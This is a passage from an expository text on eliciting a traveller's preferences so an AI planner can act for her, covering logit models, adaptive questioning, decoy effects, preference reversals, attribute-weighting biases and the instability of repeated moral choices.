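Rearranging the two-option formula gives the difference in utility from the choices:

V(A) − V(B) = ln[P(A) / P(B)]

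Suppose the traveller chooses the fast flight over the train 8 times in 10. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the flight's utility is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. If she chose it 9 times in 10, the difference would be 2.20. If she chose it every time, the formula would give an infinite difference, and the analyst would need her answers about other trips to get a usable number.

Ten answers are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% interval for 8 out of 10 runs from about 49% to 94%, which corresponds to a utility difference between roughly 0 and 2.8.

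### Prices and noise

Suppose the traveller answers many questions with varied fares, times and emissions, and the best-fitting utility is:

V = −0.01 × price − 0.20 × hours − 0.003 × kilograms of CO2

The fast flight is €80 cheaper than the train, which adds 0.8. It saves nine hours, which adds 1.8, and it emits 400 kg more, which subtracts 1.2. The difference is 1.4, so the model gives an 80% chance that she chooses the flight.

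Her willingness to pay for an improvement in an attribute is that attribute's coefficient divided by the fare's coefficient. Saving an hour adds 0.20 to her utility and saving a euro adds 0.01, so she would pay 0.20/0.01 = €20 to save an hour. She would pay 0.003/0.01 = €0.30 to avoid a kilogram of CO2. The two trips differ in utility by 1.4, which is worth 1.4/0.01 = €140, so the train's fare would have to fall from €320 to €180 for her to choose each trip half the time.

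The coefficients are harder to interpret, because their size depends on the spread of the random terms. If the traveller answered the same questions on a crowded bus and the spread doubled, the estimated coefficients would halve, to −0.005, −0.10 and −0.0015. An hour would still be worth €20, but the difference in utility between the trips would drop to 0.7 and the predicted share for the flight to 67%. Large coefficients may therefore reflect careful answers rather than strong feelings, and Louviere and colleagues urge great caution in comparing coefficients between people or settings.

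The same reasoning can be used to test surveys against real behaviour. If people have the same preferences in both, but the amount of noise differs, the two sets of coefficients should be proportional. In 1990, Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa tested this on two sets of data about travel between Dutch cities and could not reject proportionality. Louviere and colleagues say that dozens of later tests found that it approximately holds. This is encouraging for a planner that books trips, but failing to reject proportionality is weaker than confirming it, and these tests concern groups of people rather than individuals.

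Most surveys pool choices from many respondents who each answer a few questions, so a result of 8 choices out of 10 for flying may mean that eight travellers in ten always fly and two never do. The basic logit model puts those differences between people into the random term, and a planner that used the average coefficients would book flights for the two who never fly. A separate model for each person would capture the differences, but according to Louviere, Street and colleagues, most researchers believe this would require a large number of choices from each person. A common compromise is to estimate how coefficients vary across the population and start from that distribution for each new respondent.

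### What an even split can hide

If the traveller picks the fast flight five times and the train five times, the formula gives a difference of zero. She may be indifferent between them, or she may be unable to rank them and tick one because the survey requires an answer. She may not be reading the questions. Or her preference may be firm each time but change from week to week, favouring the train after a summer of floods and the flight when work is busy.

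All four cases enter the model through the random term. Louviere and colleagues define it as "all unidentified factors that impact choices", and psychologists also include the person's own variability. Louviere and colleagues point out that when the spread of this term is very large, all options get about equal shares, whatever their attributes. Asking the same question a hundred more times would estimate the even split more precisely but would not show its cause.

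Other questions can rule out some of the causes. If she isn't paying attention, she will also split her choices evenly between two trips when one is cheaper, faster and cleaner. If her views change over time, she may make the same choice several times in a row before switching, which the analyst can see if the answers are dated.

Indifference and incomparability are harder to separate, and the logit model describes neither exactly. A strictly indifferent traveller would choose the train if it were €5 cheaper, but with the coefficients above, that discount raises the train's share in the model only from 50% to 51%. The cause of a 50% split matters to a planner because it can book either trip for someone who is indifferent, but someone whose views change would want it to ask again on the day.

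### Choosing the next question

In a fixed survey, everyone answers the same questions, including many that are irrelevant to the trip being planned. In *adaptive elicitation*, the planner chooses each question based on the earlier answers. It tracks which utility functions are still possible, or how probable each one is, and updates this after every answer.

In this example, the planner has the traveller's swing weights from the previous section for price (100 points) and time (80 points), but not for emissions. It assigns equal probability to three possible emissions weights.

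| Emissions points | Implied price of CO2 | Better trip | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | €0.48 per kg | Fast flight | €128 |
| 80 | €0.64 per kg | Fast flight | €64 |
| 120 | €0.96 per kg | Train | €64 |

If the planner asks nothing more, it should book the flight, whose average advantage is (128 + 64 − 64)/3, or about €43. There is a one-in-three chance that this is a €64 mistake, so the expected loss is about €21, which is the most that any question about emissions can be worth.

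The planner could ask whether she would pay €220 to avoid 400 kg of CO2. A yes would rule out the 60-point case, making the flight and the train equally good on average. A no would leave only the 60-point case, where the flight is better. Neither answer would give the planner a reason to change the booking, so the question has no value if it is the last one, even though the planner would learn something about her weights.

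Asking her to choose between the flight and the train is worth the full €21 if she always answers according to her weights. Suppose instead that one answer in ten is wrong. If she says "train", the probability of the 120-point case rises from 33% to 82%, and the planner should book the train. The probability drops to 5% if she says "flight". Averaged over both answers, the question is worth €12.80. The planner should ask it if the time and patience it takes her to answer are worth less than that, and stop when no remaining question, or short run of questions, is worth the time and patience required.

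This calculation uses Bayes' rule, and its result is called the expected value of information. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) compared this Bayesian method with other approaches on simulated people who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Each had to find the best of 1,000 options described by three to six criteria. The Bayesian method needed 12 questions on average with three criteria and 36 with six, and recommended the best option in 97% to 100% of the runs.

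Methods based on minimax regret, which guard against the worst case among the weights still possible, did much worse. They used only 5 to 17 questions, but found the best option in just 60% of the runs with three criteria and 28% with six. The tested version permanently discarded any weights that contradicted an answer, so a single wrong answer could remove the true weights.

The Bayesian method took between 2.6 and 5.5 seconds of computing per question. Escamocher and colleagues propose a faster method, which counts how many of the person's answers each set of weights contradicts. It keeps the sets that contradict at most two more answers than the best set does, and stops when they all give the same top option. It took 0.04 seconds, with about the same accuracy and number of questions. In another test, with four criteria, it found the best option every time when up to 15% of the answers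 were wrong, and 88% of the time when a quarter were.

These figures are probably optimistic for real people. Each simulated person had fixed weights, could compare every pair of options, and was as likely to err on an easy comparison as on a close one. Real people presumably make more mistakes when the options are close, and an adaptive method tends to ask about those pairs.

### Keeping the number of unknowns small

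In the simulations with four criteria, Escamocher and colleagues needed about 21 questions for 200 options and 22 for 1,000. Increasing the number of criteria from three to six raised the number of questions from 11 to 36. The length of the interview depends mainly on how many numbers the planner has to learn about the person, and much less on how many trips are for sale.

A *factored* utility model reduces that count by splitting the utility function into parts that each involve only a few attributes. With four attributes (price, time, CO2 and seat comfort) at five levels each, an unstructured utility function has 623 unknown numbers, and an additive one has 15. But the additive form doesn't fit a traveller who minds long journeys much more in a cramped seat.

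The analyst can keep those two attributes together and separate the others:

u = f(time, comfort) + g(price) + h(CO2)

This model has 31 unknowns, about twice as many as the additive function and a twentieth as many as the unrestricted one. The questions also stay short. To learn about time and comfort, the planner can describe trips that differ only on those two attributes and hold fare and emissions fixed, because under this model the fixed levels don't affect the answer.

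A survey can ask fewer questions by leaving out interactions between attributes, but this is safe only if those interactions don't matter, and the analyst may be unable to tell from the answers whether they do. Louviere and colleagues criticise the experimental designs common in conjoint studies for this reason. These designs reduce the number of questions by mixing the effects of interactions with those of single attributes, so the analyst has to assume an additive function and cannot test that assumption. If it is wrong, estimates of willingness to pay can be far off.

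### When the other options change the answer

In the logit model, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available, though real choices often violate this. In *Probabilistic Choice Models*, the economist James Heckman (2023) notes that the model also follows from axioms by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, one of which makes this independence explicit.

De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, illustrate this with two sightseeing trips that both include free coffee. Say 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. The organiser then adds a third trip, to London without the coffee, which is plainly worse than the other London trip. If 2% chose it, the logit model would predict 68.6% for Paris and 29.4% for London with coffee. But the third option, called a decoy, can make London with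 coffee more popular than before, say 40%. An analyst who fitted a logit model to those choices would overestimate how much people like London.

A second train with the same travel time and emissions as the €320 train, but priced at €350, would be a decoy for it. If the planner showed the traveller all three trips, she might choose the €320 train more often, and the planner would then overestimate her weight on CO2.

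Researchers have proposed several corrections. Amanda Bower and Laura Balzano assume that people compare only the few attributes that vary most among the options offered. Kiran Tomlinson and Austin Benson let the weights shift with each attribute's average level across the options, and estimate the size of that shift from data. De Peuter and colleagues build on a psychological model in which a person has only a rough sense of what each option is worth, so she also checks which option is better on each attribute, and sometimes gets that wrong too. In this model, beating the decoy is evidence that the London trip with coffee is good, so someone with limited information can reasonably choose it more often. The exact calculation is too slow for practical use, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate it.

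They tested the models on four sets of human choices. For choices among three hotels, their model's prediction error was about 6% lower than the ordinary logit model's. For choices between cars with 21 features, Tomlinson and Benson's model did best, perhaps because there were too few sets of cars to train the networks on.

The gain was much larger when they checked the inferred utilities themselves. People had judged which of two voting districts was more compact, and small groups had separately ranked six sets of districts. The logit model's utilities agreed with the groups' rankings at 0.16, Tomlinson and Benson's at 0.29, and the new model's at 0.62, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Because people compared only two districts at a time, the improvement can't come from correcting for a decoy in a third position. The result matters for delegation because a planner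 needs the person's utilities, and a formula can get these wrong while predicting survey choices fairly well. The evidence is thin, though, with only six sets of rankings.

Another test used existing rankings from 75 people, who had each ranked hundreds of sets of three rental properties by value for money. De Peuter and colleagues replayed 25 adaptively chosen questions per person, and from the first answer onwards their model predicted the remaining choices better than the models it was compared with. The model can handle only sets of a fixed size, so a planner that offered two trips in one question and four in the next would need a separately trained version for each size.

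All these corrections assume that the person has stable preferences and that the other options only distort her choices. Some psychologists take the same effects as evidence that people have no such preferences. If they are right, modeling the effects better would still improve predictions, but there would be no true weights for the planner to recover.

A planner can also avoid some decoys by choosing its questions carefully. Escamocher and colleagues ask only about pairs of options that would each be the best under some set of weights, which rules out the €350 train. When a planner shows three good trips, a person's order of preference can still shift, because people also tend to favour an option between two extremes.

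## Do the answers depend on how the questions are asked?

A decoy changes people's choices by changing the options on offer. People can also rank the same options differently when only the form of the question changes, which violates procedure invariance. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found early signs of this in 1968. As Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference*, people who chose between gambles, or rated how attractive they were, went mainly by the chances of winning and losing. People who priced the same kind of gamble gave more weight to the sums of money.

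### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic reasoned that they could design pairs of bets for which the two questions would give opposite rankings. They tested this on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents. One pair looked like this:

- a safe bet, with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24;
- a long shot, with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

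Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Each gambler chose one and later named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but they put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% asked more for the long shot.

Someone who sticks to both answers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, but will buy or sell the safe bet for $2 and the long shot for $4. An experimenter sells her the long shot for $4, lets her swap it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $2. She now has $2 less and neither bet, and the experimenter can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people persisted in this pattern and could be exploited this way.

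The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments in 1979 to discredit the finding, at least as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible faults in the earlier work, including that people might behave oddly when psychologists ran the experiment. They strengthened the incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. Other economists raised the stakes, put the cash on a desk in front of the subject, or let people trade the bets in a market, and still found reversals. Two teams eliminated the reversals in the 1990s, in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

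A reversal could mean that the person's preferences are circular, or that her price and her choice don't express the same preference. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two explanations in 1990 by adding a third option, a sure sum between the two prices, such as $3 in the example above. A person who values the long shot at $4 should prefer it to $3, so if she takes the $3, she has overpriced the long shot. If she prefers the long shot to $3, $3 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot, her preferences are circular. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. The rest violated procedure invariance, and overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. A planner that checked only for cycles among a person's choices would miss most of this inconsistency.

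The usual explanation is *compatibility*, meaning that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A person who has to name a sum of money starts from the prize and adjusts downwards too little. Consistent with this, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money. The effect also occurs without risk. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one. By the same logic, asking the traveller to name a fare may lead her to give money more weight than she would when picking a ticket.

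### Choosing and matching

In a *matching* question, the person fills in a missing number to make two options equally good. The trade-off method for setting weights uses matching questions, while in a discrete choice experiment the person chooses among options.

In work published in 1975, Slovic had people match pairs of options, such as typists who differed in speed and accuracy, and then choose between the options they had just made equally attractive. They tended to pick the option that was better on the more important attribute, which for typists was accuracy. If they had been indifferent, their choices should have split roughly evenly.

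In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) proposed the *prominence hypothesis*, that the more important attribute counts for more in choosing than in matching. In one test, 104 people chose between a full clean-up of polluted beaches and a cheaper partial one, and 48% chose the full clean-up. Another 170 people did a matching task by stating the amount that would make the two programmes equally good. The researchers inferred from each amount which programme the person would choose at the actual costs. By this measure, only 12% favoured the full clean-up.

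They found an even larger gap for road safety. The programme that saved more lives, at a higher cost per life saved, accounted for 67% of direct choices but only 4% of the choices inferred from matching. If a respondent said in the matching task that the more expensive programme would be as good as the other at a cost of $40 million, she would presumably reject it at its actual cost of $55 million.

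Different people answered the two questions, so we can't tell from these figures how many individuals would have contradicted themselves. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993) came closer to measuring this in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*. They asked people how much they would pay for cleaner air and for better consumer goods, and which improvement was more valuable. When the consumer good was a computer upgrade, 41% of respondents chose cleaner air as more valuable but said they would pay more for the upgrade.

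Tversky and colleagues suggest that people choose by looking for a reason. Taking the option that is best on the most important attribute is easier than working out a trade-off, and easier to defend afterwards. Matching requires them to think about amounts. This explanation doesn't show that either answer is the true one. In the gambling studies, "overpricing" described only the direction of the gap between price and choice, and the researchers warned against assuming that the choice was right and the price wrong.

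Prominence could also explain why the traveller might choose the €320 train over the flight but name €290 as the fare that would make the two equally good. If she thinks the climate matters most in principle, emissions will count for more when she chooses a ticket than when she names a fare.

### Weights that ignore the range

The weighting methods themselves also have faults. The best documented is that people adjust an attribute's weight too little when its range changes. If value is linear, halving the range should halve the weight. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges and found too little adjustment with both methods they tested. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) compared three methods in two experiments. People's direct ratings of importance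 did not respond to the range. Their swing weights and trade-offs did, but by less than the theory requires, so asking about swings reduces the problem without solving it.

Suppose the traveller gave 60 points to the swing from 550 kg of CO2 to 50 kg, and the planner now looks for a shorter trip. The options it finds run only from 50 to 300 kg, while the price and time ranges stay the same. The new swing covers 250 kg instead of 500, so it should get 30 points, which keeps the implied price of CO2 at €0.48 a kilogram. If she gives it 60 again, each kilogram gets twice as many points and the implied price doubles to €0.96.

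Say the planner has found a flight that costs €220, takes 4 hours and emits 300 kg, and a train that costs €270, takes 8 hours and emits 50 kg. If she values her time at about €27 an hour, the train's extra fare and time add up to €157. Which one the planner books then depends on her answer about the smaller swing.

| Points for the 250 kg swing | Implied price of CO2 | Value of avoiding 250 kg | Better trip | Advantage |
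|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (full adjustment) | €0.48 per kg | €120 | Flight | €37 |
| 45 (half the adjustment) | €0.72 per kg | €180 | Train | €23 |
| 60 (no adjustment) | €0.96 per kg | €240 | Train | €83 |

Even someone who adjusts halfway gets a different ticket from the one her original answers imply.

The planner could avoid asking again by storing the price per kilogram and applying it to every trip. That would keep its bookings consistent, but the stored price would still depend on the range in the first interview. If she had started with the smaller range and said 60, the planner would have stored €0.96. Starting from the range people already have in mind doesn't seem to help, since von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on such an intuitive range were no better than the others.

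People are willing to say how important an attribute is without knowing its range, which may be part of the problem. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, reports an experiment in which some questions in the analytic hierarchy process showed the ranges and others did not. The answers did not clearly differ, though she attributes this partly to the design of the experiment.

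### Longer lists and starting numbers

The number of attributes on the list also affects the weights. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) gave people three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes in all. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. This *splitting bias* appeared with several weighting techniques. Weber and colleagues think the extra detail made those objectives more salient.

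Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, model a person who starts by dividing the weight equally among the attributes, then moves towards her real preferences but stops too early. Suppose the traveller's real weights are those from the swing questions, and she always moves exactly halfway from equal weights towards them. The designer then splits travel time into two equally important attributes, time on board and time spent waiting.

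| | Real weights | Stated, three attributes | Stated, time split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| Travel time (total) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| CO2 | 0.250 | 0.292 | 0.250 |
| Implied price of an hour | €27 | €30 | €42 |

The weight on time rises by a quarter because time now appears on the list twice. The middle column also shows *equalizing bias*, the tendency to give attributes weights that are too similar.

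Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested for this bias in 146 university students who weighted the attributes of public transport. The bias was weaker with the analytic hierarchy process and the best-worst method (where people compare every attribute with both the most and the least important one) than with SMART, swing weighting and the direct allocation of points. Arranging the attributes in a hierarchy reduced it with all five methods. But uneven weights aren't necessarily more accurate, since some people do care about several things equally. Pöyhönen counts the steeper weights that hierarchies produce as another distortion.

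Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) also object to how researchers had measured the splitting bias. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, they point out that averages over a large group cannot show what any individual did, and that averaging by itself pulls weights towards equality. In a later experiment, Pöyhönen and her colleagues found that individuals' weights did change when an attribute was split, but that the attribute could lose weight as well as gain it. A planner serves one person at a time, and if it corrected everyone by the average bias, it would make some people's weights worse.

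Splitting an attribute can change the weights even for a person who makes no mistakes. The traveller ranks emissions third, so SMARTER gives them a weight of 0.111. If the designer splits time into two halves worth 40 points each, emissions, at 60 points, move up to second place. SMARTER then gives emissions a weight of 0.271 and the two halves of time a combined weight of 0.208.

Pöyhönen observed that people move away from a method's starting number, 10 in SMART and 100 in swing weighting, in nearly even steps. With four attributes, for example, someone might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70 in SMART, and 70, 80, 90 and 100 in swing weighting. The ranking is the same, but the top attribute gets 50% of the weight under SMART and 29% under swing weighting. She concludes that the numbers often give little more than a ranking, whereas in theory they are ratios.

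*Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) calls this *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. The weights from the students in the study differed in the same direction, with SMART giving more weight to the most important attributes and less to the least important ones than swing weighting did.

Trade-off questions have no starting score, but the analyst still has to choose a reference attribute that appears in every comparison. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested whether this choice affects the weights, with 336 people who were weighting three attributes of apartments. They expected that using the most important attribute as the reference would raise the weights of the most and least important attributes and lower the weight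 of the middle one, and that using the least important attribute would do the opposite. They found a significant anchoring effect.

Verbal answers don't avoid the problem of numbers, because each phrase is still converted into one. The analytic hierarchy process usually treats "strongly more important" as a ratio of 5. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also tried a scale on which the same phrase meant 2.33. People used it in 22% of their answers on the first scale and 18% on the second, which suggests that its numerical meaning had little effect on their choice of words.

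### Comparing the methods on nuclear waste sites

No weighting method is clearly the most accurate, so a designer has no obvious one to adopt. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) had 200 people weight the attributes of possible sites for storing American nuclear waste. They compared four methods: direct ratios of importance, swing weighting, trade-offs, and *pricing out*, which puts a monetary value on each improvement.

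Each method did well on some tests and badly on others. Trade-offs, the method closest to the theory, had the lowest internal consistency, meaning the least agreement between people's rankings and their numerical answers. Ratios and swing weights were quite consistent and agreed fairly well with each other. Pricing out gave weights unlike those of the other methods, but its weights were the closest to those that managers at the US Department of Energy had given.

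Borcherding and colleagues treat agreement with the managers as a test of external validity, so they doubt the usefulness of ratios and swing weights. That test is debatable for a planner. The managers presumably knew more about waste sites, but a member of the public can reasonably have different priorities, and nobody has expert weights for the traveller's own trips. In Fischer's experiments, trade-off questions gave the most important attribute more weight than swing weighting or direct ratings did, so switching methods changes the weights in a predictable direction even when people answer carefully.

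### Do the values exist before the question?

Slovic argues that people often construct a preference while answering a question, rather than reporting, with some error, a value they already hold. They may lean on the most important attribute, start from a convenient number, ignore small differences, or bring in a new consideration that settles the matter. Different questions encourage different shortcuts and so produce different preferences.

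The reply is that people have stable values but the questions measure them badly. Many of the errors described above tend to go in one direction, so analysts can try to estimate and subtract them, as Jacobi and Hobbs do. Few of the reversals involved circular preferences. Most importantly, reversals disappeared when people repeated the task, got feedback and had something to lose, which suggests that the earlier answers were careless reports of values they already had.

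The market experiments are the best evidence for this reply, but they don't settle the question. A penalty for inconsistency rewards any consistent set of answers, whether or not it matches a preference the person had beforehand. Evidence for a hidden true value would also require people to arrive at the same ranking whichever question they started with. A planner that interviews someone once, with no penalty for contradictions, reproduces few of the conditions under which the reversals went away.

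Another experiment partly supports both views. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes a study in which people rated how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was a loss of $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. The multiples barely differed between the groups. A death from alcohol scored 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second, which implies values of $910,000 and $8,900. Across all the causes, the two groups' averages correlated at 0.94. People apparently had firm views about which deaths were worse, and by how much, but not about any death's dollar value.

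The dollar figures are hard to describe as biased reports of a true amount, since they moved with the standard. The ratios between causes look much more like something people already had in mind. Gregory and colleagues suggest a continuum. It runs from groceries, which people price all the time, through cars and homes, to clean air and endangered species, for which there may be no link between value and money. Slovic also limits his claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

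If this is right, some of the traveller's weights are more reliable than others. She has bought many tickets and may have a fairly definite idea of what five hours are worth, but she has probably never paid for a kilogram of CO2. The figure of €27 an hour should therefore change less than the €480 a tonne when the questions are asked in a new form, even though the formula treats both as equally reliable. Either figure might still be different next month, even if the questions stayed the same.

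### Helping people construct their preferences

Gregory and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from all this. If a survey partly creates the values it measures, its designers should work like architects, not like archaeologists digging for something that is already there. They wanted to replace the single question of contingent valuation ("what would you pay to clean up this lake?") with multi-attribute methods, in four steps:

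1. Groups of affected people say what matters to them about the lake, such as scenery, health and fishing jobs, and the analyst finds a measure for each.
2. The groups score the levels of each measure and set weights, with repeated checks that their ratios are consistent.
3. The analyst adds up the scores and converts them into money, using at least one item whose price is known.
4. The analyst varies the weights and scores to see which of them change the result.

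Under the proposal, fewer than a hundred people answer at length, instead of hundreds or thousands answering briefly. People can also value things without being experts on them. A resident can say how bad dead fish on the beach would be, while a biologist predicts how many there will be. The proposal should also reduce refusals. In one survey on air quality, 35% of respondents refused to name a price or said zero, even though they expressed strong values for cleaner air on other scales.

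This method depends on weights, with all the faults described above. Gregory and colleagues still consider it safer to build up a value from its parts, because people who judge a complicated option as a whole use only a few of its attributes, often without noticing. Experiments on weighting, however, give some support to judging options as a whole. Weber and colleagues found somewhat less splitting bias when weights were derived from overall judgements than when people were asked about each attribute. Von Nitzsch and Weber found a smaller range bias when they estimated the weights by regression than when they asked for ratios directly. Breaking a decision into parts seems to keep people from forgetting an attribute but to make the weights more sensitive to how the analyst divides the decision. A planner could reasonably build the formula from the parts, then check it against a few choices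 between whole trips.

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, call for a "building code", guidelines for avoiding known faults in how people construct preferences. They stress that the code must depend on whether the purpose is prediction or design. A railway that wants to forecast ticket sales should ask its questions under the conditions in which people actually buy, because whatever distorts their choices there also affects sales. A planner that acts for the traveller has more reason to help her think the trade-off through, even if her past bookings wouldn't have predicted the preference she ends up with.

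That help is also a form of influence. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about informed consent in medicine. If a patient forms a preference while talking with the doctor, the doctor can't just supply facts and leave the choice to the patient, because how the doctor presents the options helps shape that preference. MacLean wants doctors to shape preferences consciously and without dominating the patient, but offers no simple rules for doing so. An AI agent that interviews its user would be in a similar position.

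One concrete safeguard is to ask in two ways and show the person where the answers conflict. The traveller who chose the €320 train had named a matching fare of €290, so the planner can tell her that, by her own figure, the train costs €30 too much. She may realise that she forgot about emissions when she named the fare, and raise it to €330. Or she may decide that she picked the train because it felt like the responsible answer, and that she doesn't want to pay that much for it. Either way, she has seen both considerations before settling on an answer. Borcherding and colleagues recommend a similar approach, using careful interactive questioning to make trade-offs more consistent and pricing out as a second method.

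Some of these remedies have experimental support. Sun and colleagues found that using both the most and the least important attribute as references reduced the anchoring effect in trade-offs. The best-worst method also uses two opposite reference points. In a 2022 experiment by Rezaei and colleagues, it gave more weight to important attributes and less to unimportant ones than SMART or swing weighting did. This is an improvement only if SMART and swing weighting make the weights too similar. Rezaei had tested this earlier on a problem with pictures, for which he could calculate the correct weights, and both methods did overweight the less important attributes. However, judging quantities in a picture is a different task from deciding what one cares about.

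There is less evidence that teaching people the method helps. Pöyhönen reports that people who understood it better showed less bias when the list of attributes changed, but she calls the result very preliminary because the groups were small. Gregory and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which multi-attribute methods reduced disagreement between polarised groups. That is useful for a public decision, though people can agree more without being more accurate. Because the true weights are unknown, most researchers in this area judge a method by whether people's answers are consistent, and a method that led everyone to the same consistent but unsuitable answer would pass that test.

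It is also unclear how serious these biases are in practice. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000), in *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, were surprised to find no reports of them from real applications. They believe that the risk exists and that analysts have ignored it. Pöyhönen thinks there are no reports because nobody checks for the biases. She considers any of the usual methods acceptable if a skilled analyst guides the person through the inconsistencies, and asks whether the methods can describe a person's preferences reliably without one. She warns that the laboratory results apply most directly to surveys in which people answer weighting questions on paper with no further discussion. A traveller who fills in a planner's questionnaire alone is in much the same situation.

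## Does a person give the same answer twice?

A person may answer a planner's question differently a week later, even if the question is worded perfectly. Psychologists check for this with test-retest studies, in which the same people answer the same questions again after a delay. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) object that most surveys used to teach AI systems people's moral preferences ask each question only once, which cannot show whether a person would give the same answer the next day.

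### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each session, a participant chose 60 times which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants could do up to ten sessions over two weeks, five days a week. The smaller study described patients by the decades of life they would gain, their child dependents, their past drinking and their criminal record. The larger one used years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

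Six cases appeared in every session, once in the smaller study and twice in the larger one, so each participant could judge a case up to 10 or 20 times. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the features to make the repeats harder to notice. They designed three of the cases to have an obvious answer and three to divide people. In one divisive case, patient A would gain 10 years, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, would work 20 hours a week and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, would work 40 hours a week and was obese. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

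The researchers measured stability as the share of repetitions in which a person gave their more frequent answer, so someone who picks A in 8 of 10 repetitions is 80% stable. Average stability was about 99% in the obvious cases, 86% to 88% in the larger study's three divisive cases, and 90% in the only case that really divided people in the smaller study. The abstract gives a rate of changed answers of around 10% to 18% for controversial cases, but the averages for these four cases imply 10% to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people analysed in the larger study never changed an answer to any repeated case.

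Many participants dropped out, so the results cover only the 19 and 52 people who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers. These people may have been more careful than those who left. They also had nothing at stake, so doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently, or less.

### How bad is 86%?

The score cannot fall below 50%, because the more frequent answer always makes up at least half. Someone who decided every case by tossing a coin would usually score higher than that, since ten tosses split evenly only about a quarter of the time. Their average would be about 62% over ten repetitions and 59% over twenty. An average of 86% over twenty repetitions is therefore about two-thirds of the way from coin-tossing to perfect stability.

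The score also makes change look rarer than it would in an ordinary retest. Suppose a participant picks A 17 times out of 20. Her score is 85%, but two of her answers drawn at random would differ 27% of the time. The averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report imply that two answers by the same person to a divisive case in the larger study would differ roughly 18% to 21% of the time. This figure is better than the score for comparisons with studies that ask only twice.

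### Close calls

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the case described above, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the others. The larger study also asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in under 2% of the repeated cases. The number of differences between the patients explained little either, since one obvious case differed on all five features and its answers were still 99% stable.

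Difficulty was a better predictor of consistency. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a logit model to each person's choices and used the weights to score both patients in each case. In the divisive cases, people answered more consistently when the two scores were further apart (correlation 0.43). Part of this correlation may be an artifact of the method, because the fitted choices included the repeated cases, so someone who split her answers evenly on a case also pulled its two scores together.

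Inconsistent answers are a problem for adaptive elicitation because a person is most likely to change her answer on close pairs, which also provide the most information about where she draws the line between two options.

### A new model for every session

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and used it to predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person gave the same prediction for about 80% of pairs. For comparison, they simulated someone who always followed one rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever had waited longest and using other features only to break ties. Models fitted to this simulated person's sessions matched on 88% to 89% of pairs. The researchers took the gap as evidence that real people change how they decide from session to session.

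The comparison is too weak to show that a person's weights change, because the simulated person never made a mistake. A real person with constant weights and occasional errors would also produce models that disagree more than the simulated person's. A fairer simulation would include errors at the rate observed in the repeated cases.

Models of different people agreed on 73% to 75% of pairs, so participants seemed to agree with themselves only about six percentage points more often than with strangers. The true gap is probably larger, because the models compared between people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, while those compared within a person were each fitted to only one. But a planner that interviews its user once also has only one session. If these results carried over, a formula fitted to a second interview would disagree with the first formula on about one pair in five.

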